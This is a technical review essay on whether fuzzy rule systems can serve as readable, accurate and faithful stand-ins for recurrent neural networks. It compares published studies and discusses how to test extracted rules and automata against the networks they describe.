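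A full rule base needs a rule for every combination of fuzzy sets, so five inputs with three sets each make 3^5 = 243 rules, with five conditions per rule. Every remembered value is another input, so two state variables with three sets each would raise the total to 3^7 = 2,187 rules, and each rule would also have to give the next value of both variables.

One remedy is to delete rules that rarely fire. In their desalination study, Khaled and colleagues started with 27 rules, from three inputs with three fuzzy sets each, and kept the 15 that the training data meaningfully activated.

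Another remedy is to split the rule base into modules. Five inputs can go through a chain of four modules, each with two inputs and nine rules, which needs 36 rules instead of 243. Such splits score very well on structural measures. *An Exploratory Study of Hierarchical Fuzzy Systems Approach in Recommendation System* (2020) reports that splitting a career advice system into four modules raised its readability index from 0.06 to 0.49. However, the whole system scored the same as each module, so the index apparently doesn't measure the work of following a result from one module to the next. In a chain, every module after the first takes another module's output as an input, and that output may not represent anything a person could name.

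Researchers faced the same problem when they began to build deep fuzzy systems. In *Survey on Deep Fuzzy Systems in regression applications* (2022), Júnior, Mendes and colleagues reviewed 23 of these systems. They judged nine of the eleven built from stacked fuzzy modules to be transparent, but only six of the twelve that combined fuzzy rules with ordinary deep networks. Even a stack with two conditions per rule was readable only one module at a time. Only five of the 23 papers discussed interpretability, which researchers often assumed such systems had by default.

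### The six cases side by side

The table compares the systems from the previous sections. The fifth case has two rows because its two best-known designs differ so much.

| System | Task | Rules | Conditions per rule | Do the conditions have names? | Baselines beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | warning of breakouts in a steel mill | one per combination of words | 3 for a single sensor | yes | no comparison |
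| Fuzzy automaton built into a network | following a random automaton with 100 states | one per transition | 2 | yes if a person designs the automaton, except for copied states | no comparison |
| Neuron-by-neuron translation | any logistic layer, here 600 units with 600 inputs | 600 | 1,200 | inputs yes, units no | none, same outputs as the network |
| All-permutations rule base | recognizing a formal language | 2^m for m units | m | only if someone can interpret the units | none, same outputs as the network |
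| Trained rules, Lee and Teng | predicting an artificial process | 16 | 2 | not reliably, because feedback moves the sets | other fuzzy networks |
| Trained rules, Juang and Lin | predicting the same process | 5 | 3 | inputs yes, memory no | an earlier recurrent network |
| Rules that choose among reservoirs | estimating butane in a refinery | 4 | 6 | yes, but the conclusions are networks | reservoir networks and fuzzy networks without feedback |

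The first four rows provide almost no evidence of how much accuracy a model loses by being readable. Nobody compared the hand-written rules or the automaton with a trained network, and an exact translation is as accurate as its network, however hard it is to read.

In the last three rows, the named conditions mostly describe the present, while the memory is held in unnamed parts, such as the reservoirs of Wang and Dang. These systems therefore don't show how much accuracy would be lost by making the memory itself readable.

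### Training for two goals at once

The loss of accuracy is easier to measure when a program trains models for accuracy and readability together. Usually no single model is best at both, so researchers look for the Pareto front, the set of models for which no other model is better on one goal without being worse on the other.

The simplest method minimizes a weighted sum of the two goals, but it can miss good compromises. Suppose model A has an error of 0 and an overlap between its fuzzy sets of 1, model C has an error of 1 and an overlap of 0, and model B has 0.6 on both. All three are on the Pareto front. For any weights that add up to 1, either A or C has a weighted sum of at most 0.5, while B always has 0.6. Training on the weighted sum would therefore never produce B, although many people would prefer it.

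In their work on alternating optimization, Khaled and colleagues avoid the sum by taking turns. Their program, X-ANFIS, repeats three steps:

1. It calculates the best conclusions for the current fuzzy sets by least squares.
2. It moves the centres and widths of the sets to reduce the prediction error.
3. It moves only the centres, so that the distance between neighbouring sets gets closer to a target.

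The distance between two sets with centres c₁ and c₂ and widths d₁ and d₂ is

D = √((c₁ − c₂)² + (d₁ − d₂)²)

on inputs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Training stops when the error on separate validation data no longer improves.

They tested the program on nine public data sets of 308 to 35,040 examples, covering subjects such as concrete strength, bicycle hire and power plant output. Every model had five rules. The baseline was ANFIS, a standard method that trains fuzzy rules for accuracy alone. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the target that a model explains, for five of the nine data sets.

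| Data set | R², accuracy only | R², alternating | D, accuracy only | D, alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil noise | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Concrete strength | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Energy efficiency | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Bicycle hire per day | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Power plant | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.50 |

Across the nine data sets, the average R² fell from about 0.77 to 0.75. Most of the loss came from the airfoil data, and on the other eight sets R² never fell by more than 0.02. The weighted sum did much worse. When Khaled and colleagues tried 500 weights on the power plant data, D rose above 0.25 only in models with an R² below 0.8.

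The loss of accuracy looks very small, but the gain in readability is less clear. If five centres lie between 0 and 1, neighbours are at most 0.25 apart on average. An average D of 0.50 must therefore come partly from differences in width. If all the gaps were equal, neighbouring sets would have to differ in width by about 0.43. A narrow set and a wide set with the same centre can count as clearly distinct by this measure, even though a person would struggle to find a good word for each.

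The experiment also held the number of rules at five and did not account for their length. One data set, on superconductors, has 81 inputs. Khaled and colleagues write that so many inputs "did not pose an interpretability challenge", but in the standard form they describe, each rule has one condition per input. I doubt anyone could use a rule with 81 conditions, however distinct its fuzzy sets are. They do acknowledge a problem with larger rule bases. With 50 rules, they had to choose between leaving gaps in the range and letting the sets lose their meaning.

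None of these models has a memory, so the result doesn't apply directly to recurrent systems. Step 3 could keep the input sets of a recurrent fuzzy network apart, but it wouldn't name the internal variables.

### Solar forecasts without a hidden state

Fuzzy rules can also forecast the next value in a sequence directly from the latest readings, without a hidden state. In *NFISIS*, Alves and de Aguiar (2025) used this approach to forecast the daily output of four solar installations in central Australia, using data from 2021 and 2022.

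The NTSK method builds each rule starting from its conclusion. It sorts the training days by how much the target value changed, divides the range of changes into equal intervals and makes one rule for each interval. The fuzzy sets in a rule's conditions come from the average and spread of the readings on the days in that rule's interval. In the GEN-NTSK version, a genetic algorithm also chooses which readings to use.

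The table gives errors on Wang and Dang's scale, on which always predicting the average would score about 1. GEN-NTSK is the version with weighted least squares, and exTS is an older fuzzy system that adds rules as data arrive. Alice and Yulara are the two sites.

| Model | Alice 1A | Alice 38 | Yulara 1 | Yulara 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 0.93 | 0.94 | 1.08 | 1.39 |
| LSTM | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.16 | 1.43 |
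| GRU | 1.16 | 0.94 | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Convolutional network | 1.01 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| GEN-NTSK (13 to 19 rules) | 0.92 | 1.12 | 1.04 | 0.97 |
| exTS (3 to 5 rules) | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.97 |

GEN-NTSK beat the LSTM on three of the four series, though by only 0.003 on Alice 1A. The older exTS also beat the LSTM on three, with far fewer rules. On every series except Yulara 1, the model with the lowest error of all 30 was an older fuzzy system rather than a new one.

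Most of these scores are so close to 1 that the models barely improved on a constant forecast. Today's readings may contain little information about tomorrow's clouds. On Yulara 5, the LSTM did much worse than a constant forecast, which suggests that it overfitted or was badly trained. Beating it there is therefore weak evidence that fuzzy rules can replace a working recurrent network.

The rules are also harder to read than one would expect from their number. Alves and de Aguiar print a version for Alice 1A that has four rules with six conditions each. Rule 2 predicts a fall in power of between 0.18 and 1.37, and rule 3 predicts anything from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 1.01. Yet their conditions are almost the same, with current power at about 2.18 in one and 2.24 in the other. By the published formula, a day that fits rule 2 perfectly also fits rule 3 to degree 0.97. These rules would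 be simple by a structural count, but a person who knew today's readings couldn't tell which one to believe.

### Do rules really match recurrent networks?

Several papers claim that readable rules forecast at least as well as recurrent networks. The credibility of these claims depends on how fair and demanding the comparisons are.

Tuning is the most common weakness in these comparisons. Alves and de Aguiar searched over settings for all their models, which is better than using defaults, but they don't say which data they used to choose them. Their table doesn't include a simple forecast such as "tomorrow will be like today". Wang and Dang didn't compare their fuzzy network with an LSTM, and the LSTM in the stock market study by Ožbot and colleagues clearly overfitted.

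Comparisons rarely use models of equal size. Alves and de Aguiar give rule counts for most of their fuzzy models but no parameter counts for any model. Parameter counts matter for both kinds of model because a large LSTM can overfit two years of daily data, and a fuzzy rule that contains a reservoir can have hundreds of weights even if it is written as one line of text.

The tasks also require little memory. The artificial process depends on only a few past steps, the solar forecasts are for one day ahead, and Salimi-Badr and Ebadzadeh's network only had to reproduce letters it had already learned. An LSTM's gates are meant to carry information over long gaps, so these tasks are unlikely to reveal any advantage it has.

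No one seems to have tested readable fuzzy rules at the scale of language. Yang and colleagues used fuzzy rules to translate and summarize text, but each rule contained a whole transformer, so their results provide little evidence about readable rules.

### When readability costs nothing

Some researchers argue that choosing a readable model doesn't reduce accuracy on small or noisy tasks. Their reasoning is sound. A few broad rules can't fit the noise in the training data the way a flexible model can, so the simpler model may do just as well on new data.

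The desalination study by Khaled and colleagues, which predicted how much water passes through a membrane from 709 laboratory measurements, supports this view. Their 15 rules used fixed sets for "low", "medium" and "high" and had an average error of 7.0%, compared with 8.2% for fuzzy rules that a clustering program had fitted to the data. The absolute errors were practically equal, at 0.486 and 0.49. Khaled and colleagues also seem to have chosen a setting by its error on the test data, which makes the 7.0% look better than it should.

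The clustering program's 18 rules also show that a rule count can be misleading. Khaled and colleagues treat having 18 rules rather than 15 as a disadvantage, but at the precision they print, the 18 include only four different rules, one of which appears eight times. A person could read those four with weights attached, although their fuzzy sets overlap heavily.

Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues ran a broader test on ten public classification tasks. Their method builds a tree of conditions such as "age is high", choosing at each point the condition that best separates the classes. The table compares it with other ways of learning rules.

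| Method | Type of rule | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4.5 | ordinary | 131.9 | 8.1 | 83.6% |
| CART | ordinary | 39.8 | 5.8 | 81.8% |
| FRR | fuzzy | 13.8 | 1.9 | 81.1% |
| RIPPER | ordinary | 16.0 | 2.0 | 76.9% |
| Their fuzzy tree | fuzzy | 10.4 | 2.3 | 76.9% |

On average, the fuzzy tree was 6.7 percentage points less accurate than C4.5, but it had about a twelfth as many rules. Adjusting the fuzzy sets to the data recovered 2.8 points. RIPPER uses ordinary true-or-false conditions, and its small rule base was as accurate as the fuzzy tree, so the loss probably comes from having few rules rather than from fuzziness. The training method also matters, since FRR came within a point of CART's accuracy with about a third as many rules.

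The fuzzy tree beat C4.5 on three small tasks out of ten, with 106, 178 and 690 examples, but it lost by 17 points on a set of 101 animals. A small data set may help, then, but it doesn't guarantee that the readable model will be as accurate. The outcome probably depends on whether "low", "medium" and "high" happen to fall near the boundaries between the classes.

I find the case for readability without loss of accuracy convincing for some small tables of data. It is much weaker for recurrent networks, because the supporting examples either have no memory or need very little.

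### Can people read the rules?

All these measures are proxies for whether a person who reads the rules can predict the output. No published experiment appears to test this for a recurrent fuzzy system, and it is hard to find one even for fuzzy rules without memory.

The closest study, *RuleMatrix* (2018), used ordinary rules, not fuzzy ones. Nine people aged 22 to 30 worked with an interactive display of 20 rules that a program had extracted from a model. Each rule had one to three conditions. The participants answered most questions correctly and took just under 15 minutes on average for twelve tasks, but they slowed down when they had to search and compare several rules. Fuzzy systems may be harder to follow, because several rules usually fire at once and the reader also has to work out a weighted average.

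Displays made for fuzzy rules have had even less testing. "Fingram" diagrams show each rule as a point and the interactions between rules as lines. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) notes that the designers of fingrams didn't evaluate them with users.

According to *From knowledge-based to data-driven modeling of fuzzy rule-based systems* (2017), the claim that rules are easier to understand than formulas is "simply taken for granted", and researchers rarely discuss what the user sees. Showing membership functions may overload users with technical detail, while showing only words hides where "high" begins. Fernandez-Peralta, Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Crisp complexity of fuzzy classifiers*, add that some users don't know fuzzy logic, and propose translating fuzzy classifiers into ordinary rules.

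In a simple experiment, researchers could give people the rules, the current state and the next input, and ask them to predict the next output and then the output twenty steps later. The three rules that produce the tent map suggest that some people would do well on the first question and fail completely on the second. Counting the rules or checking the fuzzy sets would not reveal this difference.

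## Whether the rules stay faithful to the network

Someone who can predict exactly what a set of rules will do may still be wrong about the network, because the rules may not match it. That risk depends on how the rules relate to the network.

### Four ways for rules to relate to a network

An exact translation, such as the rules of Benítez and colleagues or the all-permutations rule base, matches the network on every input and at every sequence length until someone rounds a weight or simplifies the rules.

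*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) contrasts exact readings with rules fitted to a finished network. In the networks it covers, neurons can correspond to formulas in a many-valued logic. If every neuron meets a certain condition, the formula represents the network exactly. Otherwise, a similarity score measures how good the approximation is. The paper's claim that fitted rules always leave an "irreducible fidelity gap" is too strong. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how to build an automaton from a recurrent network by merging sequences that leave it in the same hidden state. If the hidden states are identical, merging loses nothing, because every later output will be the same given the same inputs.

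When the rule base is itself the model, as in the steel mill or the trained networks of Juang and Lin, a unit still may not do what its label suggests. Checking this requires comparing the unit's values with the quantity it is named after, because comparing the rules with the system can't show whether the label is right.

The rules that choose among reservoirs govern only part of a network, so any claim that they are faithful should cover only each reservoir's share of the output.

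Finally, people can fit rules to imitate a trained network, as DeepSeer's diagrams do. Only testing or a proof can show how closely these rules match the network. The same is true of an exact translation once it is simplified, although the size of each dropped term gives a starting point for a proof.

### How a small error grows

Imitating a recurrent network is harder than imitating a feedforward one because the rules have to continue from their own mistakes. Suppose that, from the same state and input, the rules' next state differs from the network's by at most e. Suppose also that the network's update stretches the difference between any two states by a factor of at most q. If the rules are off by d before a step, the network's update turns that gap into at most qd, and the rules add a new error of at most e. The gap after the step is therefore at most qd + e. Starting from no gap, the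 error after T steps is at most

e + qe + q²e + … + q^(T−1)e = e(q^T − 1)/(q − 1)

or simply Te if q is exactly 1. The table gives this limit for e = 0.01.

| Stretching factor q | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

With q = 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1, however long the sequence is. With q = 1.1, the upper limit on the error passes 1 at step 26. States between 0 and 1 cannot be more than 1 apart, so a limit above 1, such as 11.6, gives no information about the error.

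A test that resets the rules to the network's state before every step measures only e, so it would give the same score in all three rows. Measuring e is also difficult, because the formula uses the one-step error at the states that the rules reach. Once the rules drift, those may be states the network never visits, which a test on the network's own states would miss.

The formula covers the worst case, so a large limit doesn't prove that the rules fail. The logistic unit with weights of 8 that remembered its starting value can double a small difference near 0.5 in one step, which makes the overall limit useless after seven steps. But between 0.9 and 1, with its input on, the same unit shrinks differences to less than a third at each step. Rules that start in that range with a one-step error of 0.01 stay within 0.015 of the unit as long as the input stays on. The worst case does occur near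 0.5, where states of 0.49 and 0.51 end up at opposite extremes.

A network with q = 0.9 everywhere is easy to imitate, but it forgets, like the reservoirs of Wang and Dang. To remember a fact indefinitely, a network has to keep at least two states apart, so its update can't shrink all differences. The long memory that makes recurrent networks useful therefore also makes approximate rules risky. Approximation is safest when a memory's states are clearly separated, which is one reason the crisp states that some trained networks develop are helpful.

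### Automata from recurrent networks

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how closely fuzzy rules match an LSTM or GRU over whole sequences. The best evidence comes from work on finite automata, which researchers have extracted from recurrent networks since the early 1990s.

According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), Casey proved in 1996 that a recurrent network that robustly learns a regular language must organize its states to correspond to the language's automaton. The usual method for extracting that automaton therefore clusters similar hidden states into automaton states, counts which symbols lead from one cluster to another, and merges equivalent states.

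In *A Machine Learning Method for Extracting Symbolic Knowledge from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Vahed and Omlin (2004) warn that clustering shortcuts, such as limiting the number of clusters or how much of the state space is explored, can produce an automaton that misrepresents the network, perhaps even on the training strings. They propose learning the automaton from the network's inputs and outputs alone.

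Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested how much the result depends on the type of network. They compared five types:

- simple recurrent networks;
- second-order networks, which multiply states by inputs as in Giles and colleagues' construction;
- multiplicative-integration networks (MI-RNNs), which approximate that product with fewer weights;
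- LSTMs;
- GRUs.

Each network learned one of the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of small regular languages over 0 and 1. The networks for any one grammar had about the same number of parameters, and all reached 100% accuracy on the training strings. For each pairing of network type and grammar, Wang and colleagues trained networks from ten random starting states. They then extracted one automaton from each trained network for every number of clusters from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 automata per pairing.

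On the simplest grammar, which accepts only strings of 1s, all network types often gave the correct automaton. On the other simple grammars, the success rate of most types rarely exceeded 50%. Of the two hardest grammars, one accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s, and the other accepts strings in which the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by a multiple of three. Only the second-order networks and MI-RNNs ever gave a correct automaton for these. The simple networks, LSTMs and GRUs never did, in 130 attempts each.

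The failure of LSTMs and GRUs is surprising because they had learned the training strings faster than the other networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that their hidden states may not form separate clusters, and that the gates may distinguish the states in some other way. Another possible reason for the LSTMs' failure is that the clusters left out the memory cell, since the description of the method mentions clustering only the hidden state. An LSTM could then have the same hidden state at two moments but behave differently afterward. This wouldn't explain the GRUs' failure, because they have no separate cell.

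These results are a serious warning for anyone who hopes to extract an automaton from a gated network, but they don't quite measure faithfulness, because Wang and colleagues scored each automaton against the grammar instead of the network's outputs. An automaton might be marked wrong for accurately describing a network that had learned the wrong rule, or marked correct despite failing to reproduce the network's mistakes. The test strings were also no longer than the training strings, at most 16 symbols, so they couldn't show errors that build up over time. Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, notes that researchers often use "fidelity" for agreement with the training data, which has a similar problem.

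High accuracy can be very weak evidence that an extracted automaton is correct. On the grammar that accepts only repetitions of "10", automata extracted from simple networks classified almost 100% of strings correctly, but only about 10% of the automata were correct. That language contains just seven of the 32,764 binary strings with 2 to 14 symbols, so an automaton that rejected every string would be about 99.98% accurate. Wang and colleagues repeated accepted strings to balance the training data, but test data needs balancing too.

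### Agreement on real text

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the extracted model with the network in *Weighted Automata Extraction and Explanation of Recurrent Neural Networks*. One LSTM sorted news titles into seven topics with 81% accuracy, and another detected toxic comments with 90% accuracy. The extracted model was a weighted automaton, which spreads its weight over several states at once, a little like a fuzzy automaton. For each word, a table gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. Wei and colleagues formed the states by clustering the LSTM's output probabilities after each word, with 40 clusters for the news titles and 20 for the comments.

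This is difficult with natural language because most words are rare. The news data have a vocabulary of 20,317 words, and Wei and colleagues estimate that a typical word occurs about twice. Two occurrences can fill at most two of the 40 rows in that word's table. The percentages below show how often the automaton chose the same label as the LSTM on test texts at each step as Wei and colleagues improved their method.

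| Method | News topics | Toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| missing rows left empty | 26% | 57% |
| missing rows filled evenly | 60% | 86% |
| missing rows filled from similar states | 80% | 91% |
| plus a fixed chance of staying in the same state | 82% | 92% |
| plus artificially varied training texts | 84% | 94% |

These results are free-running, since the automaton ran from the first word to the last without correction. They show that a finite model can follow an LSTM fairly well on short texts. However, the score also depends on choices unrelated to the LSTM. Filling the missing rows evenly instead of leaving them empty raised the news score by 34 points.

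Whether a change makes the automaton more faithful to the network also depends on the measure. The fixed chance of staying in the same state helps the automaton retain earlier words, and it made the two models' labels agree slightly more often. But it also increased the distance between their output probabilities, from 0.10 to 0.13 on the news data.

Two models can agree because both are right, so the automaton's 94% agreement with the LSTM may not mean that it imitates the LSTM closely. Two unrelated classifiers that each label about 90% of comments correctly as toxic or harmless would agree on 82% of them if their mistakes were independent. A better test is whether the automaton repeats the LSTM's mistakes. The LSTM was wrong on about 10% of the comments, and the automaton disagreed with it on 6%. If all the disagreements fell on the LSTM's mistakes, the automaton repeated only 40% of them.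 The same calculation gives about 16% on the news data. The true figures may be much higher, but they can't be calculated from overall agreement alone.

The automaton is also not readable as it stands. With 40 states and 20,317 words, its tables hold about 32.5 million numbers. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that such tables are hard to grasp, and they use the tables to compute which words influence the LSTM's decisions rather than showing the tables to people.

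Other researchers have adapted extraction to measured numbers, which is closer to what fuzzy rules need. *A Global Post hoc XAI Method for Interpreting LSTM* converts each time series into a short list of symbols, clusters the LSTM's hidden states to build an automaton, and reports high fidelity between the automaton and the LSTM. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract automata that can accept infinitely many inputs. Fuzzy rules extracted from the same networks could compete with these automata, and their overlapping sets might suit gradual inputs better than fixed symbols.

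### Can a computer prove that they match?

Testing can find differences between the rules and the network, but only a proof can show that there are none. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) shows that no program can decide, for every automaton and every recurrent network of one common type, whether the two assign the same weights to all strings. These networks assign a weight to every string and use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

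The proof uses the fact that these networks can simulate any computer program if they can store numbers with unlimited precision. For any program, one can build a network that matches a one-state automaton as long as the program keeps running and differs from it once the program stops. A general test for equivalence could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, but Alan Turing proved that no general method can do this.

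Real networks store numbers with limited precision, so this result doesn't apply to them directly. A layer of 600 units with 16 bits each has a finite number of states, up to 2^9600, so a computer could check them all in principle but not in practice.

Limiting the length of the strings makes the question decidable but still hard. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that the worst-case running time of any correct method grows faster than any power of the problem's size. This is partly because they count the maximum length only by its number of digits, so a length of one million adds just a few digits to the problem's size. Checking every string is hard anyway, since there are about 10^15 binary strings of length 50.

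More encouragingly, Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that if the network defines a proper probability distribution over strings, a program can decide whether the network and a probabilistic automaton differ by more than a tolerance c on any string. The program checks strings until those checked account for at least 1 − c of the total probability in each model. Every remaining string then has a probability of at most c in both models, so the two probabilities can't differ by more than c.

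That guarantee is weak for long strings. There are over a million binary strings of length 20, so nearly all have tiny probabilities, and with c = 0.01, two models could disagree completely about which long strings are likely and still pass. With a limit on string length, the problem is NP-hard, which means no fast general method is known and most experts expect that none exists. Marzouk and de la Higuera argue that this extends to LSTMs and GRUs. But the network in their proof has no real memory, and the difficulty comes from a specially built automaton, so a small, readable automaton may be easier to check. They leave open whether exact equivalence is also undecidable for logistic and tanh networks, the types that the fuzzy translations cover.

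Wurm studied the same question for rules about feedforward ReLU networks. To make a rule like "if x₁ and x₃ are big and x₂ is small, the output is big" precise enough to check, Wurm restates it as the claim that raising x₁ and x₃ and lowering x₂ never lowers the output. Checking such a rule is co-NP-complete. One counterexample quickly proves it false, but no fast general method is known for proving that none exists. Wurm's version also leaves out the membership functions, so a network could pass the check even if the rule gave the wrong degree for every input.

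A single step of a recurrent network is a feedforward computation, so fifty steps amount to a feedforward network fifty times as deep. The difficulty of verification therefore carries over to recurrent ReLU networks run for a limited number of steps. However, all these results concern the hardest cases. Giles and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, their constructed network follows its automaton because its units stay far from their switching points. Verification may be easy for networks with such margins, even though it is hard in general.

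### Guarantees from samples

A weaker kind of guarantee comes from random testing. Ghosh and Neider (2020), in *A Formal Language Approach to Explaining RNNs*, explain networks that accept or reject sequences with formulas in linear temporal logic, a language for statements such as "every a is immediately followed by b". A person can also restrict the question, for instance to sequences that contain an a. Their program proposes a formula, compares it with the network on random sequences, and revises it whenever the two disagree. If it accepts the i-th proposal, that formula has passed

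(i ln 2 − ln δ)/ε

random tests, rounded up. The probability that the formula disagrees with the network on a random sequence is then below ε, with confidence of at least 1 − δ. For an error rate below 1% with 95% confidence, the first proposal needs 369 tests and the tenth 993.

The same procedure could check fuzzy rules, because it needs only the outputs of the two systems. Its guarantee holds only for the distribution that the test sequences come from. If nearly all of them have fewer than 50 symbols, the rules could disagree with the network on every sequence of 500 symbols and still pass. The language chosen for an explanation also limits what the explanation can describe. For example, linear temporal logic has no formula for "an even number of 1s", although a two-state automaton can recognize sequences with this property.

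### What an adequate test would contain

An adequate test would compare the rules with the network's own outputs, including the wrong ones, so it doesn't require knowing the right answers. In *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences*, Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019) extracted automata from an LSTM and also applied their method to electrical diagrams, whose underlying grammar is unknown. They note that the extracted knowledge is hard to judge in such cases without experiments or an expert. Checking whether the automaton matches the LSTM is easier, since anyone can run both on new sequences.

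A test should run the rules on their own earlier outputs, over sequences longer than those in training. If the network learned from sequences of 100 steps, the test could use 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and report at each length how often the rules and the network agree and when they first differ. A good example is *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), which scores each extracted machine on how well it predicts the transformer's outputs at the last ten positions of long test sequences, and reports the average length up to which the machine makes no mistakes. The method found the correct machine whenever the transformer had learned the language. When the transformer failed on longer sequences, the method ran until its time limit and returned a large machine. Likewise, if a network behaves erratically on long sequences, a short set of rules may not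 be able to stay faithful to it.

For fuzzy rules, the test should also compare the states at every step and report agreement separately for the network's mistakes and for rare outputs. Trained networks for such a test already exist. *TAYSIR Competition* (Eyraud, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest in which participants extracted simpler models from networks trained on artificial and real sequences.

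Rules can match a network on every sequence without describing how the network works. In the two-unit pump network, A records whether the latest reading was a drop, and the rule for B is "B comes on if the pressure drops and A was on". If a unit C is added that always has the same value as A, and B receives its signal from C instead of A, the rule still predicts B correctly on every possible sequence, although A no longer affects B.

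Changing a unit's state directly shows how the rule differs from the network. After one pressure drop, A and C are both on. If someone then switches A off and the pressure drops again, the rule predicts that B will stay off, but B switches on because C is still on. To test a whole rule base this way, researchers would change one unit at a time, use the rules to predict the next state, and compare the prediction with the network's actual next state. They should then run both for many steps, because the two neurons described as "x and h" differ mainly in how long they retain information.

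Interventions can put a network into states that never occur in normal operation, as this test does by setting A and C to different states. A rule that fails the test is wrong about the mechanism, but that may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the pump alarm. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving a unit only values that it took on real sequences, and by changing units together if they always change together in normal operation. If switching off A and C at once keeps B off, the label "the latest reading was a drop" belongs to the pair.

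In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach with small transformers. They first rewrote each transformer exactly as a program in RASP, a family of simple programming languages, then used interventions to find a small part of the program that was enough to do the task. This often produced a short, readable program for transformers that still worked on inputs longer than those in training. The same two steps suit fuzzy rules, because exact translations already exist for logistic and tanh units. Researchers could start from the full rule base and remove a condition only if the remaining rules still predict what the network does after interventions, rather than because its weight is small.
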